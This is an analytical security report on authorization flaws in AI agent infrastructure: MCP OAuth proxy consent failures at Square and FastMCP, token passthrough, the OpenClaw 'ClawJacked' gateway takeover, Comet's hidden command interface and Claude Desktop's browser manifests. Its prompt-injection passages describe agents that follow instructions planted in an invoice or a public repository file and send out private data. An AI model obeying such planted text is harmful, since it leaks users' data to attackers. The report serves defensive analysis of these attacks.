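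Zhou and colleagues found that 114 of the 119 servers in their sample accepted any redirect address from an anonymous registrant. Some of the 114 may not have been open to the whole attack, which also depends on whether the third party remembered consent and whether the proxy asked for its own. The figure also doesn't represent MCP servers in general, because the researchers chose only servers that supported dynamic registration.

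**Binding `state` to the browser session** prevents one person's consent from being used in another person's browser. Without this check, an outsider can approve client B on the proxy's consent page in their own browser, then have Maria's browser complete the authorization. The proxy would then have a record of consent that Maria did not give. For each authorization, the proxy creates a random `state` value, which works like a CSRF token, and ties it to a cookie in the browser used to give consent. When the third party sends a browser back, the proxy checks that the returned value matches that browser's cookie, then deletes the value.

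The guidance forbids the proxy from setting the cookie until the user approves, because setting it when the consent page is displayed could give a browser proof of consent before anyone had agreed. It also requires a cookie name beginning with `__Host-`, which stops other subdomains of the same site from planting their own cookie. Obsidian Security had found that weakness in Wix's MCP server, although exploiting it would also have required control of a Wix subdomain.

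The third party largely controls the two remaining conditions. It could stop remembering consent, but it would then have to ask users repeatedly. It could also run its own MCP server and let clients register with it directly, so that no proxy would need a shared client ID.

The MCP revision of July 28, 2026 deprecates dynamic registration in favor of Client ID Metadata Documents, according to WorkOS (2026). A client's ID becomes the web address of a file that lists its name and redirect addresses, and the authorization server checks each request against that file. An outsider cannot edit client A's file but can still publish one for client B, so a proxy with a fixed client ID still needs consent for each client. Adoption started slowly, and Obsidian Security found support on only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers.

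### Square and FastMCP

Square, a payments company, ran an MCP server with tools for querying merchant data and processing transactions. The server asked users to approve each client, but Obsidian Security found that it did not tie that approval to the browser that later returned from Square's authorization server. A merchant who had connected before could therefore give an outsider access by clicking one link. In a demonstration with a test client, Obsidian Security reached Square's API with the victim's access. The exposed data included transaction history and bank account details.

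Square's first fix restricted redirect addresses at registration, but only for new clients, so a client that had registered earlier with an unsuitable address kept working. A proxy that tightens its registration rules also has to recheck or remove its existing clients. In July and August 2025, Obsidian Security reported the flaws it had found at several companies, which fixed them in late September.

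FastMCP, a Python package for building MCP servers, had several related flaws. GitHub's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes one in a setup from the package's documentation that used Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service for organizations. Entra ID doesn't support dynamic registration, so FastMCP registered new clients itself and used one fixed client ID for all of them at Microsoft. Entra ID stored the user's consent, and FastMCP did not ask for its own. Together, these four conditions allowed account takeover. Version 2.13.0 fixed the problem.

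A second advisory, GitHub's *FastMCP* (2026), followed in March. FastMCP had a consent page by then, but like Square's server, it did not check that the browser returning from the sign-in provider had given consent. The reporter confirmed the flaw with GitHub as the provider and concluded from the source code that it affected every provider that can skip its consent screen. The advisory does not attribute the flaw to the providers, since skipping the screen for a client the user has already approved is a legitimate convenience. Version 3.2.0 added the missing check, four months after MCP's guidance was updated to explain it.

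According to Aikido's *fastmcp is vulnerable to Confused Deputy* (2026), FastMCP versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4 could still, in some configurations, reuse a remembered approval without showing the consent page, even when another website had sent the browser to the proxy. Version 3.3.0 checks a header that shows whether the request came from a different site, and displays the consent page if it did or if the header is missing.

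Researchers found these flaws by testing and reading code. Neither Obsidian Security nor the two GitHub advisories report that anyone exploited them against real customers. Adding a consent page is only part of the fix, since Square and FastMCP both had one and were still vulnerable.

### Token passthrough

If the client supplied a token for the accounting service, the proxy could forward it and avoid the second OAuth flow. MCP's guidance calls this token passthrough and forbids it. The ban covers two mistakes that often occur together: accepting a token without checking that it was meant for the MCP server, and sending the same token on to another service.

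The accounting service may set rate limits or monitor traffic on the assumption that a token belongs to a particular kind of caller. Passthrough makes that assumption unreliable. It can also cause the service to log a request under an identity other than that of the proxy that sent it. If the proxy checks nothing, someone with a stolen token can extract data through the proxy.

Obsidian Security found an unnamed server that combined passthrough with the consent failure. The server gave MCP clients a token containing the user's name and access key for the company's backend. An outsider who obtained one could call the backend directly, bypassing any limits in the server's tools.

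Developers have complained that the ban left them without a clear alternative. In *MCPs identity crisis*, peteski22 (2025) argued that the June 2025 specification gave no standard way for an MCP server to authenticate to the service behind it, and that even official implementations could not follow its best practices. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* now explains that the server may act as an OAuth client of that service and must use a separate token issued by the service's authorization server. Another option is token exchange, which trades one token for another.

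This answers the complaint, but it also recommends the two-token arrangement in which the consent failure occurs. Obsidian Security lists the ban on token passthrough among the reasons companies build proxies. The ban is still sound because developers can fix a proxy's consent step, while a service that receives forwarded tokens has no good way to tell who is using them.

### Audience binding

A server can refuse a token meant for another server only if the token identifies its intended recipient. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) defines a `resource` parameter for this purpose. The client includes the server's address in both its authorization request and its token request. The authorization server then records that address, or an identifier for it, as the token's audience. A server should accept a token only if the token's audience includes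 that server.

A scope such as `contacts` does not limit where a token works. If a client requests several scopes for several services, it is in effect asking for every scope at every service. Any service that receives the token could also use it at the others. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name one service per token. When several customers share a host, the service's address should include the part that identifies the customer.

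FastMCP lacked this check until version 2.14.2. According to GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026), the package ignored the `resource` value and issued every token for the proxy's own base address. A malicious MCP server could therefore name an honest proxy's authorization server as its own. A user who connected to the malicious server would get a token from the honest proxy and hand it over, and the malicious server could then use it at the honest server. The honest server couldn't detect this because the token had the usual audience. The advisory's description rates the severity as medium because the consent screen showed the honest server's name, but adds that a user might not see it. GitHub's database entry rates it as high.

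The protection depends on the authorization server restricting each token's audience, which RFC 8707 recommends but does not require. MCP requires clients to send the `resource` parameter and MCP servers to verify that each token was issued for them. If the authorization server ignores the parameter, the MCP server must confirm in some other way that it is the intended recipient.

Audience binding would not have stopped client B, because the proxy issued client B's token for use at the proxy itself, so the audience was correct. The error occurred earlier, when the proxy issued a token for Maria's account to a client she had not approved.

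### Valid tokens and injected text

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) classifies 38 threats to MCP systems and groups them by the kind of countermeasure they need. The proxy failure belongs to MCP-04, "Privilege Escalation & Confused Deputy", in the category for access control and logic drift. That entry also covers a shared server that runs a low-privilege client's request with the server's full permissions. Indirect prompt injection is a separate threat, MCP-20, in a category for prompt injection.

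Suppose the accounting proxy has all the fixes. Maria approves client A on a page that names it, the code goes to the correct address, and the token has the right audience. Client A then reads an invoice containing an instruction to send her customer list to the supplier, and the agent follows it. The proxy receives a valid request from a client that Maria approved, and the request passes every OAuth check.

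Shen and colleagues describe a real incident of this kind from 2025. Attackers put malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A developer's assistant was allowed to read both public and private repositories. When it read one of the malicious files through an MCP tool, the text led it to call a second tool and send out data from private repositories.

Narrower scopes would limit the damage, since a token that covers only the public repository cannot open the private ones. But an MCP client often doesn't know which scopes a task needs. Under the November 2025 specification, if a server's first refusal doesn't specify the required scopes, the client should request every scope on the server's published list and let the user decide on the consent screen. The list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, so how narrow the token is depends on how carefully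 the server's developers wrote the list. Shen and colleagues also recommend checking the intent and arguments of each tool call before it runs, which OAuth does not do.

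## OpenClaw: a web page taking control of an agent on the same machine

When a program accepts connections only from the user's own computer, its developers may assume that every request comes from the user and relax their checks. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, did this until February 2026. Oasis Security, which sells access controls for AI agents, found that a malicious web page could use a visitor's browser to connect to the assistant, guess its password and take control of it. News reports called the flaw ClawJacked.

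### The gateway

OpenClaw runs on the user's machine and connects a language model to messaging services, calendars, files and development tools. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) describes its two main parts. The gateway is a server that manages conversations with the model, routes messages and stores the configuration, including keys for AI providers and messaging platforms. The nodes are companion apps on phones and computers, which register with the gateway and let it run commands, use the camera or read contacts.

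The gateway is a protocol bridge. Programs such as OpenClaw's web dashboard and command-line tool send it requests over WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections that stay open. The gateway turns these requests into prompts to the model, Slack messages or commands to a phone, using its own keys and pairings with the nodes. A connecting program must supply a password or a long random token. It also sends its client type, and the gateway grants it a set of scopes.

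By default, the gateway listens only on 127.0.0.1, a loopback address that a computer uses to connect to itself, so other computers can't reach it directly. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) traces this default to an assumption that anything with local access can be trusted.

### Why a website can reach a local program

A web browser also runs on the user's computer, so when a page from any site asks it to connect to 127.0.0.1, it connects to a program on that computer. For ordinary web requests, the same-origin policy stops the page from reading the reply unless the server opts in through Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS), a set of response headers that list which origins may read the reply. Browsers don't apply this rule to WebSockets. They send the page's origin in the Origin header of the opening request, and the server has to decide whether to accept the connection.

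According to Luz, most WebSocket servers don't check that header. A page that connects to one can send messages and read the replies, whereas an attacker using cross-site request forgery usually can't see the reply.

Local connections are hard for browser makers to block because legitimate sites use them too. Mohanathas (2017), in *Don't treat loopback addresses...*, asked the developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, to allow more of these connections, and gave the example of Spotify's website controlling the Spotify desktop app. Other developers in the discussion added examples of sites that program Arduino circuit boards or send payments to card terminals. Arduino had worked around Safari's restrictions by installing its own certificate on users' machines, and its representative considered this much worse than allowing the connection.

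### Three missing checks

Luz found three faults in the gateway, none of which was enough for the attack without the others.

Browsers set the Origin header, and a page's script cannot change it. But OpenClaw's gateway checked the header only if a client identified itself as the web dashboard or the chat widget. The developers saw no need to check it for the command-line tool or the phone apps, because those don't run in a browser. A script in a web page could therefore avoid the check by identifying itself as the command-line tool.

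The gateway also automatically approved new devices that connected from a loopback address, although the user normally has to confirm each new device. Connections from the user's browser always came from a loopback address. This automatic approval is silent inheritance, because the user had started OpenClaw and opened a web page but had never decided to trust the page's author.

Finally, the gateway did not limit password guesses over loopback connections, and it neither counted nor recorded failed attempts. Other callers could make 10 attempts a minute, and exceeding the limit locked them out for five minutes. Luz measured more than 300 guesses a second from a script in a browser, even though each guess needed a new connection and a cryptographic signature. The table compares how long it would take to try every password on a list at that speed and at the normal limit.

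| Passwords on the list | At 300 guesses a second | At 10 guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under a second | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | About 30 seconds | About 17 hours |
| 100,000 | About 5 minutes | About 7 days |

The attack depended on a weak password. At 300 guesses a second, trying every eight-character combination of lowercase letters and digits would take about 300 years, and a long random token would take far longer. Oasis Security's summary therefore overstates the danger for some users when it describes a takeover by any website with no user interaction. GitHub's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), OpenClaw's own advisory, calls the flaw serious but conditional. The user had to have chosen password sign-in with a guessable password, and then had to open the attacker's page. However, the normal limit on guesses would not have protected someone who used one of the 100 most common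 passwords and left the page open for ten minutes.

### What the attacker gained

A correct guess gave the page a session with administrator-level scopes. According to Luz, the session could read past conversations and send the agent new instructions. It could also post through the user's connected messaging services and run commands on paired devices. The gateway removed secret values from its configuration before returning it, but the session could change the configuration, for example to switch AI providers. Each device had a policy on which commands it would accept, but the session could also edit the approval rules on the device.

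The attacker could make changes that lasted after the user closed the page, such as scheduling recurring tasks, approving more devices or rewriting the agent's memory files.

Oasis Security tested the attack from an unrelated website open in a browser. The script guessed the password, connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the agent, with no visible sign to the user. The company says an attacker could also have told the agent to search Slack for API keys or copy files from paired devices, but it doesn't report trying either.

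### Why the address was not proof of identity

The operating system correctly reported that the connection came from 127.0.0.1, which means a program on the same machine. That program was a browser, which runs code from sites the user may never have visited before. The gateway therefore couldn't use the source address to determine whether the user or a web page had initiated the request.

The browser is a confused deputy here under Gallo's definition. The page's author cannot open a connection from inside the user's machine, but the browser runs there and opens one to an address the page designates. The gateway made this much more dangerous by approving local callers automatically and letting them make unlimited password guesses. Guessing the password is an ordinary attack on a credential, and an attacker who succeeds can use the password like any stolen one.

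MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, had an earlier flaw of the same kind, CVE-2025-49596. The tool's local proxy could start programs on the developer's machine. Before version 0.14.1, released in June 2025, the proxy required no authentication, so a malicious web page could make it run a command. The attacker didn't need to read the reply, because sending the request was enough to run the command. Version 0.14.1 added a session token and an origin check.

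Local servers also have to guard against DNS rebinding, which exploits the way browsers identify origins by name. An attacker's domain first points to the attacker's server, which delivers the page. The attacker then points the domain to 127.0.0.1. Because the name is the same, the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site and lets the page read its replies. The local server can detect this from the Host header, which contains the name the browser requested. It should check both Host and Origin against a fixed list of allowed values. Checking only that they match each other isn't enough, because after rebinding both contain the attacker's domain.

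### The repair and two later flaws

OpenClaw's developers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within a day of the report. According to GitHub, the gateway now checks the origin of direct browser connections, not just those from the dashboard and chat widget. It also limits password guesses from web pages open on the same machine. The user must approve new devices that connect from a browser, unless they connect through the dashboard, whose origin the gateway already checked.

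The fix made an exception for connections that arrived through a trusted proxy, a server in front of the gateway that signs users in and adds their identity to each request. The gateway skipped the new origin check if a connection had proxy headers. GitHub's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) describes how an untrusted site could get administrator access this way. The page inherited the identity that the proxy supplied, so it didn't need to guess a password. OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): enforce browser origin check regardless of proxy headers* removed the exception, and NVD's *CVE-2026-32302* (2026) links the repair to version 2026.3.11.

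According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026), attackers could bypass the limit on password guesses in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31 by sending fake device tokens with their guesses.

A sound local check has to combine several kinds of evidence, since each shows something different:

| Evidence | Who supplies it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback source address | The operating system | Some program on this machine opened the connection |
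| Declared client type | The program or script connecting | Nothing reliable |
| Origin header | The browser, if the caller is a web page | Which site's page asked for the connection |
| Long random token | The caller, who must already have it | The caller knows the secret |
| Approval of a new device | The user | The user agreed to trust that device |

Checking the Origin header protects against web pages but not against a malicious program on the same machine, which can set the header to any value. The gateway therefore also needs a random secret that nobody can guess, but that secret can still leak. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes an earlier flaw, fixed in version 2026.1.29, in which a malicious page obtained the gateway's token and used it to connect through the victim's browser. A strict origin check would have been a second barrier to that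 connection.

### The CVE number and evidence of attacks

ClawJacked's identifier is CVE-2026-32025. VulnCheck's record, *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), links to OpenClaw's advisory and gives the same fixed version. Some reports, such as Particle.news' *OpenClaw Patches ‘ClawJacked’ Takeover Flaw as Ecosystem Faces Ongoing Security Threats*, mistakenly give CVE-2026-25253, which belongs to the earlier token theft.

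The severity scores differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about where the attacker is. VulnCheck rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 (high), treating it as a network attack by someone with no privileges. GitHub's database lists the same score under an older version of the rating system, but 5.7 (medium) under the newer one. The 5.7 score is based on an attacker with local access and some privileges, which is close to the assumption that caused the flaw.

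There is no good evidence that anyone used the flaw against real users. On March 20, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation in the CVE record. The OECD's *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* claims that attackers exploited the flaw, but this AI-generated entry doesn't identify a case. CISA's assessment is more credible, although an attack might have been hard to notice because the gateway didn't log failed guesses.

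### Permission prompts in browsers

Browser makers have also restricted websites' access to local networks. WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft specification edited at Google, would require websites to get permission before contacting the user's local network, partly to prevent attacks on home routers. Google (2025) offered an early version for testing in Chrome 138, and Luz dates the first general release, in Chrome 142, to October 2025. That release covered ordinary web requests but not WebSockets, so in February 2026 a page in Chrome could still reach OpenClaw's gateway without a permission prompt.

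Chrome 147 closed that gap on April 7, 2026, by asking the user before a public site opens a WebSocket to a local address (Google, *Chrome 147*, 2026). Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) put the use of such connections at roughly 0.1 percent and said that fraud-detection scripts probably inflated the figure. Chromium's developers had delayed the restriction several times while discussing it with affected developers. The restriction doesn't cover Android WebView, which Android apps use to display web pages.

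Firefox took longer. Luz reports that the browser's restrictions began in January 2026 but applied by default only to people who had chosen strict tracking protection. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual release to desktop users in versions 151 to 153, with Android to follow. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) confirm that version 153 turned the restrictions on for all users on July 21.

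Luz believed that Firefox's early version already checked WebSockets, but smayya's *Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets* describes a later change that stopped the browser from skipping them. That change went into Firefox 154, and CyberInsider reports that the final release included it. MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026) give the release date as August 18.

| Browser | In February 2026 | By late August 2026 |
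|---|---|---|
| Chrome | No prompt for local WebSockets | Prompt since version 147 |
| Firefox | No default protection for most users | Prompt for WebSockets since version 154 |
| Safari | Blocks unencrypted local WebSockets from HTTPS pages | Same block, no permission prompt |

Safari's block is a side effect of its rule against mixed content (unencrypted content in an encrypted page). Chrome and Firefox exempt loopback addresses from this kind of rule, but Safari doesn't. Safari's rule stopped the OpenClaw attack from an HTTPS page, but it doesn't apply if the page itself is unencrypted. In March 2026, a developer in the discussion that Mohanathas started described serving a site to Safari users over plain HTTP so that it could connect to a local program, and an attacker can do the same. The block has also weakened for some other content. WebKit's developers restored some local loading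 in March 2025, after *Loading is blocked when trying to load localhost content from HTTPS website* (Kataoka, 2024) reported that a login service had stopped working.

John Wilander, a WebKit developer, argued in the Mohanathas discussion that prompts should be a last resort because ordinary users can't judge what a local connection might do. Wilander preferred designs such as letting a site choose one local port and then blocking the rest, so that it couldn't scan the machine for programs. In August 2026 the researcher Gunes Acar asked in the same discussion whether WebKit had made progress on these ideas, and noted that Safari was the only major browser without such protection.

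The wording of Chrome's prompt supports Wilander's objection. QZ, whose software lets websites use local printers, quotes the prompt as "Access other apps and services on this device". It identifies the website but not the local program, so a user who expects a printing request could unknowingly give the site access to OpenClaw. A single-port design would limit the damage, but a site could still attack OpenClaw if it chose OpenClaw's port.

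Chrome's prompt should help against DNS rebinding, because it depends on the local program's address, not its name. It doesn't cover a page that another program on the same machine serves from a loopback address, since Google defines restricted requests as those from a public site or elsewhere on the local network. It also doesn't apply to native messaging, which doesn't use the network.

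## Comet and Claude Desktop: links from browser extensions to local programs

OpenClaw's gateway listened on a local port, which any web page could try to reach. A company can avoid this by connecting a browser extension directly to a program on the user's machine. Web pages then have no port to contact, and the browser can identify the extension to the program. But the connection still leads out of the browser, so someone has to decide to allow it. Two disputes centered on whether users had made that decision, one over Perplexity's browser Comet in November 2025 and one over Anthropic's app Claude Desktop in April 2026.

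### How native messaging works

A browser runs pages and extensions in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that keeps them away from the user's files and other programs. Native messaging is the standard way for an extension to get help from outside it. Suppose an accounting firm offers an extension that saves invoices to disk. The firm's installer puts a helper program on the computer and registers it with a small file, the manifest:

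```
{
  "name": "com.example.invoice_saver",
  "description": "Saves invoices to a folder",
  "path": "/Applications/InvoiceSaver.app/helper",
  "type": "stdio",
  "allowed_origins": ["chrome-extension://<extension ID>/"]
}
```

The `path` field locates the program, and `allowed_origins` lists the extensions that can start it. Chrome accepts no wildcards in this list, so the firm has to give the ID of each extension. When the user saves an invoice, four things happen:

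1. The extension asks the browser for the program by name. It can do this only if it has declared the `nativeMessaging` permission.
2. The browser finds the manifest and checks that the extension's ID is on the list.
3. The browser starts the program as a separate process and tells it which extension called.
4. The extension and the program exchange messages through standard input and output, the channels that programs ordinarily use to read and write text.

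According to Chrome for Developers, scripts that an extension inserts into web pages can't make the request themselves and have to send a message to the extension's background code, which can pass it on. An ordinary web page also has to go through the extension. Eric Lawrence of Microsoft, in text/plain's *Web-to-App Communication* (2020), considers this much safer than the older practice of letting pages reach powerful local programs through ActiveX controls. But he warns that a careless implementation can create serious vulnerabilities, because the helper runs with all the rights of the user's account. It can open any file the user can open, connect to the network and show windows.

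The browser supplies the extension's ID, which is better evidence of who is calling than the client type OpenClaw's gateway relied on, which any script could declare. The manifest is easier to tamper with. An installer needs no administrator rights to register a program for one user, and on Windows that registration normally overrides an administrator's machine-wide one. Companies can set a policy that makes the browser ignore user-level registrations. Lawrence notes that Microsoft's security recommendations for Edge include this policy, so that only programs the organization has installed can receive messages.

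### Comet's private MCP interface

Comet is a browser with a built-in AI agent. SquareX, a company that sells browser security software, reported in *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* that Comet included two extensions that users could not turn off or see in the extensions panel. Comet Analytics processed browser data and monitored the agent, and Comet Agentic carried out the agent's actions. SquareX also found an interface, `chrome.perplexity.mcp.addStdioServer`, that let Comet Agentic run commands on the computer.

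The interface's name refers to a common way of using MCP, in which an AI application runs a command to start an MCP server on the same machine and then communicates with it through standard input and output. Adding such a server therefore means choosing a command to run. With native messaging, the invoice extension could start only the program specified in the manifest, but Comet's interface let the caller choose the program, and SquareX found that it would run any command.

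The built-in extensions accepted messages only from pages on perplexity.ai and its subdomains. To get around this, a SquareX researcher turned on developer mode, a setting that allows extensions from outside the official store, and installed a malicious extension with the same ID as Comet Analytics. This extension inserted a script into a perplexity.ai page. The script sent a command to Comet Agentic, which ran it through the MCP interface and started the WannaCry ransomware.

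Comet Agentic was the confused deputy. The malicious extension didn't have permission to start programs on the computer, but Comet Agentic did, and it ran a command the malicious extension had chosen. Checking that the message came from perplexity.ai didn't help, because the inserted script shared the page's origin, as advertising scripts do in WebMCP.

A cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in Perplexity's website would have made the attack much easier. Such a flaw lets an attacker run a script as part of one of the site's own pages. On an eligible perplexity.ai page, that script could have sent commands to Comet Agentic without developer mode or a malicious extension. The user would only have had to open the page. In Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of security research, said a real attacker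 would more likely use XSS or intercept network traffic than install an extension. SquareX did not demonstrate either route. Sharma said the company chose an extension so it could show what the interface allowed without breaking into Perplexity's systems.

### Perplexity's reply

SquareX says it notified Perplexity on November 4, 2025, and received no answer. It published its report on November 19, and Perplexity then disabled the interface in an unannounced update. The next day a Perplexity spokesperson disputed the report in a statement to Help Net Security.

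Perplexity objected that the video showed "a human doing what they claim the Comet agent is doing", since a person had turned on developer mode and installed the malware by hand. The company also said it was "categorically false" that Comet gave extensions local access without consent. It said users set up local MCP servers themselves and specify the exact command to run, and that any further command, such as one from an AI tool call, needs the user's confirmation. According to Perplexity, the supposedly hidden interface was simply how Comet ran these servers.

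SquareX had also warned that an attacker might get in by phishing a Perplexity employee. The spokesperson replied that this mattered only if the employee had access to Comet's production systems, that every technology company faces the same risk, and that SquareX knew nothing about Perplexity's internal safeguards. Perplexity had disabled the interface out of an "abundance of caution", because publicity for what it considered fake research would encourage others to try their own attacks.

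Sharma replied that SquareX had never claimed that Comet installed the malicious extension. The researchers had not added a local MCP server, specified a command in Comet's settings or answered a consent prompt. The attack had worked on every copy of Comet they tried on macOS and Windows, and Sharma said researchers outside SquareX had reproduced it.

The two accounts of consent are compatible if Comet asked for permission in the screens where users add servers but did not check for it in the underlying interface. Users who added a server through those screens would see a prompt, while a message sent directly to Comet Agentic would bypass it. SquareX's demonstration supports this explanation. In its statement, Perplexity did not explain how the command ran without a prompt or say that the interface itself enforced consent.

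Perplexity's point about developer mode gives some reason to think an attack is unlikely. Few people install extensions this way, and someone who can be talked into it might also be talked into running a malicious program directly. But extensions normally stay inside the browser's sandbox, whereas a malicious one in Comet could start any program. SquareX found no evidence that Perplexity had misused the interface, and found no similar interface in other AI browsers.

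### Claude Desktop's manifests

Claude Desktop is an app for using Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Alexander Hanff, a privacy researcher, had installed it on his Mac but had never installed a Claude browser extension there. While debugging his own native messaging program, he found a manifest from Anthropic in the Brave browser's folder. He published the finding in April 2026 in That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*. The manifest named a helper program inside the Claude app and approved three extension IDs. One belongs to Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's public browser extension. Hanff does not identify the other two.

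On a second Mac, Hanff found seven identical manifests, for Chrome, Edge, Brave, Arc, Vivaldi, Opera and Chromium. Of these browsers, his list of installed applications includes only Chrome and Brave, so five of the manifests were for browsers that weren't installed (his text says four). Claude Desktop's log recorded the installations, and macOS metadata linked the files to the app that wrote the log. The Chrome manifest dated from December 20, 2025 and the others from January 19, 2026, but Claude Desktop had rewritten all seven on April 16. The logs contained 31 completed installations. Hanff concluded that the app restores the files every time it starts, so deleting them has no lasting effect.

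Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) reports that users on several social networks confirmed the main finding. eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that Noah Kenney, a security researcher at Digital 520, also confirmed it. These reports concern macOS, and Malwarebytes did not know whether the app did the same on Windows or Linux.

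According to Trail of Bits' troubleshooting guide, *claude-in-chrome-troubleshooting*, the manifest arrived with Claude Desktop's browser automation for Cowork, the part of the app in which Claude carries out tasks. The manifest could also interfere with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which has a separate manifest for the same extension. If the extension connected to the wrong helper, the user saw an error saying the extension wasn't connected, although everything seemed to be running. The guide suggests disabling one of the two manifests. If Claude Desktop does restore its manifest at every start, disabling that one works only until the user next opens the app.

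### What the dormant link could do

The helper named in the manifest starts only when an extension with an approved ID calls it, and Hanff acknowledges that nothing was happening on his machine. He objects that the permission was already in place. Someone who later installed Claude in Chrome just to use Claude on web pages would also connect it to the desktop app, without being asked about the connection. This is silent inheritance, although the user would have chosen to install both programs.

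Once the link is active, authority can pass in both directions. The extension can send messages to a helper that has the user's rights on the computer, and Claude can use the browser. Hanff bases his description of Claude's browser abilities on Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, which covers the programming tool. Claude can open any site where the user is signed in, read pages, fill in forms and record the session. Applying this description to Claude Desktop is reasonable because both products work through the same extension, but Malwarebytes notes that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the data that passes over Claude Desktop's link.

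Hanff also argues that anyone who compromised an approved extension could immediately run code outside the sandbox, which his evidence does not establish. A compromised extension could start Anthropic's helper and send it messages, but the damage would depend on which messages the helper accepted, and Hanff did not test that. Antiy CERT's *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (2026), from a Chinese security company, calls the link a complete set of preconditions for remote intrusion. The report bases this on reasoning about a possible attack and does not report a working one.

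The same caution applies to Hanff's use of Anthropic's figures on prompt injection. In the company's tests of Claude in Chrome, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without defenses and 11.2 percent with them. Hanff uses the figure without defenses when he writes that prompt injection could compromise the preinstalled feature about one time in four. The tests also measured only whether an attacker could mislead Claude in the browser, not whether an attacker could get through the extension to the local helper.

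Hanff's claim that the manifest removes an obstacle is better supported. An extension can't write its own manifest, so without one a compromised extension would need another program on the machine to write it. Hanff adds that writing the file would require a prompt or higher privileges, but Lawrence's account of user-level registration shows that an ordinary installer needs no administrator rights. The IDs also offer some protection because, as Antiy explains, an attacker can't publish an extension in the official store under an ID that belongs to Anthropic. A user might still install a fake one manually, which is how SquareX's demonstration on Comet began.

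### Anthropic's response, and the words "spyware" and "backdoor"

When Malwarebytes published on April 22, it had found no response from Anthropic and received no reply to its own request for one. eWeek reported on April 27 that the company still had not commented publicly. In That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post*, Hanff printed a letter that gave Anthropic 72 hours to remove the manifests and demanded that it not restore them until the user installed the extension. He argued that placing them violated the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires informed consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. On that reading, the legal question is whether someone who installs the desktop app has also requested browser control.

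Antiy wrote in June that Anthropic had since added an authorization switch and a pop-up but had kept the underlying design. Antiy gives no version number and cites no statement from Anthropic, so this is weak evidence of a change. A clearer change came in August, when Anthropic gave Cowork its own browser. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes it as needing no extension and sharing nothing from the user's browser unless the user chooses to. According to Anthropic's help pages, people who already use Claude in Chrome keep it as their default and can switch with the "Preferred browser" setting. Cowork's browser makes the link to the user's own browser unnecessary for many tasks, but Anthropic did not present it as an answer to Hanff, and choosing a browser for Claude is a separate step from removing a manifest.

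"Spyware" usually means software that secretly collects information about its user. Neither Hanff nor the people who checked his work found that the manifests or the helper had collected anything. Hanff concedes that the spying has not happened by calling it "pre-installed spyware capability". Malwarebytes considered the word "spyware" unfair, and Kenney rejected it too, although both accepted the facts behind it.

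"Backdoor" fits a little better, because Claude Desktop set up a way out of the browser that most users had no reason to look for. But a backdoor normally lets someone bypass a system's access controls. Here the browser still checked the extension's ID, the file had Anthropic's name on it, and no outsider gained access just because the file was there. Writing manifests for several browsers at once isn't unusual. The library documented in pkg.go.dev's *chromemsg* (2024) does it for Chrome, Arc, Edge and Vivaldi. The narrower, accurate complaint is that Anthropic authorized a connection in advance, in browsers the user hadn't chosen, without telling the user.

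### How the two links compare

| | Comet, before the November 2025 update | Claude Desktop, as Hanff found it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can call | Comet Agentic, on a message from a perplexity.ai page | Extensions with one of three approved IDs |
| Who decided this | Perplexity, which says users consent to each local server | Anthropic, through the desktop app |
| Can the user see it? | No, the extensions are hidden | Only by finding the files or reading the app's log |
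| Can the user revoke it? | No, the extensions cannot be turned off | Deleted files return; removing the app or the extension breaks the link |
| If an approved caller is compromised | The attacker can run any command | The attacker can start the helper and send it messages |

Comet's link was more dangerous than Claude Desktop's. It was active on every installation, and SquareX showed that a command sent through it would run. Claude Desktop's link needed an extension that many users didn't have, and it connected to one fixed program. Anthropic compares less favorably on consent, because Perplexity described a point at which users agreed to a local server, while Hanff saw no such point during Claude Desktop's installation, first launch or normal use.

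### Measures for a local link

Anthropic already had a better installation procedure in Claude Code. By October 2026, its documentation said that the tool writes a manifest when the user first turns on browser integration. If Claude needs the browser and the extension is missing, the user can install it, decline, or stop the tool from asking again. A programming project's settings files can't turn the integration on. Anthropic explains that a downloaded project must not be able to connect Claude to the user's browser.

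Hanff wanted Claude Desktop to write a manifest only after the user had installed the extension, and only for that browser. He would treat the click in the extension store as consent. That click is weak evidence of consent to a local link, because a person may want the extension only for reading web pages. He also proposed asking the user the first time the extension tries to contact the helper, which addresses this problem. SquareX asked Perplexity to disable local MCP, tell users about it and let them opt out. An opt-out helps only people who know the feature exists, so a link that can run commands should be off until the user turns it on.

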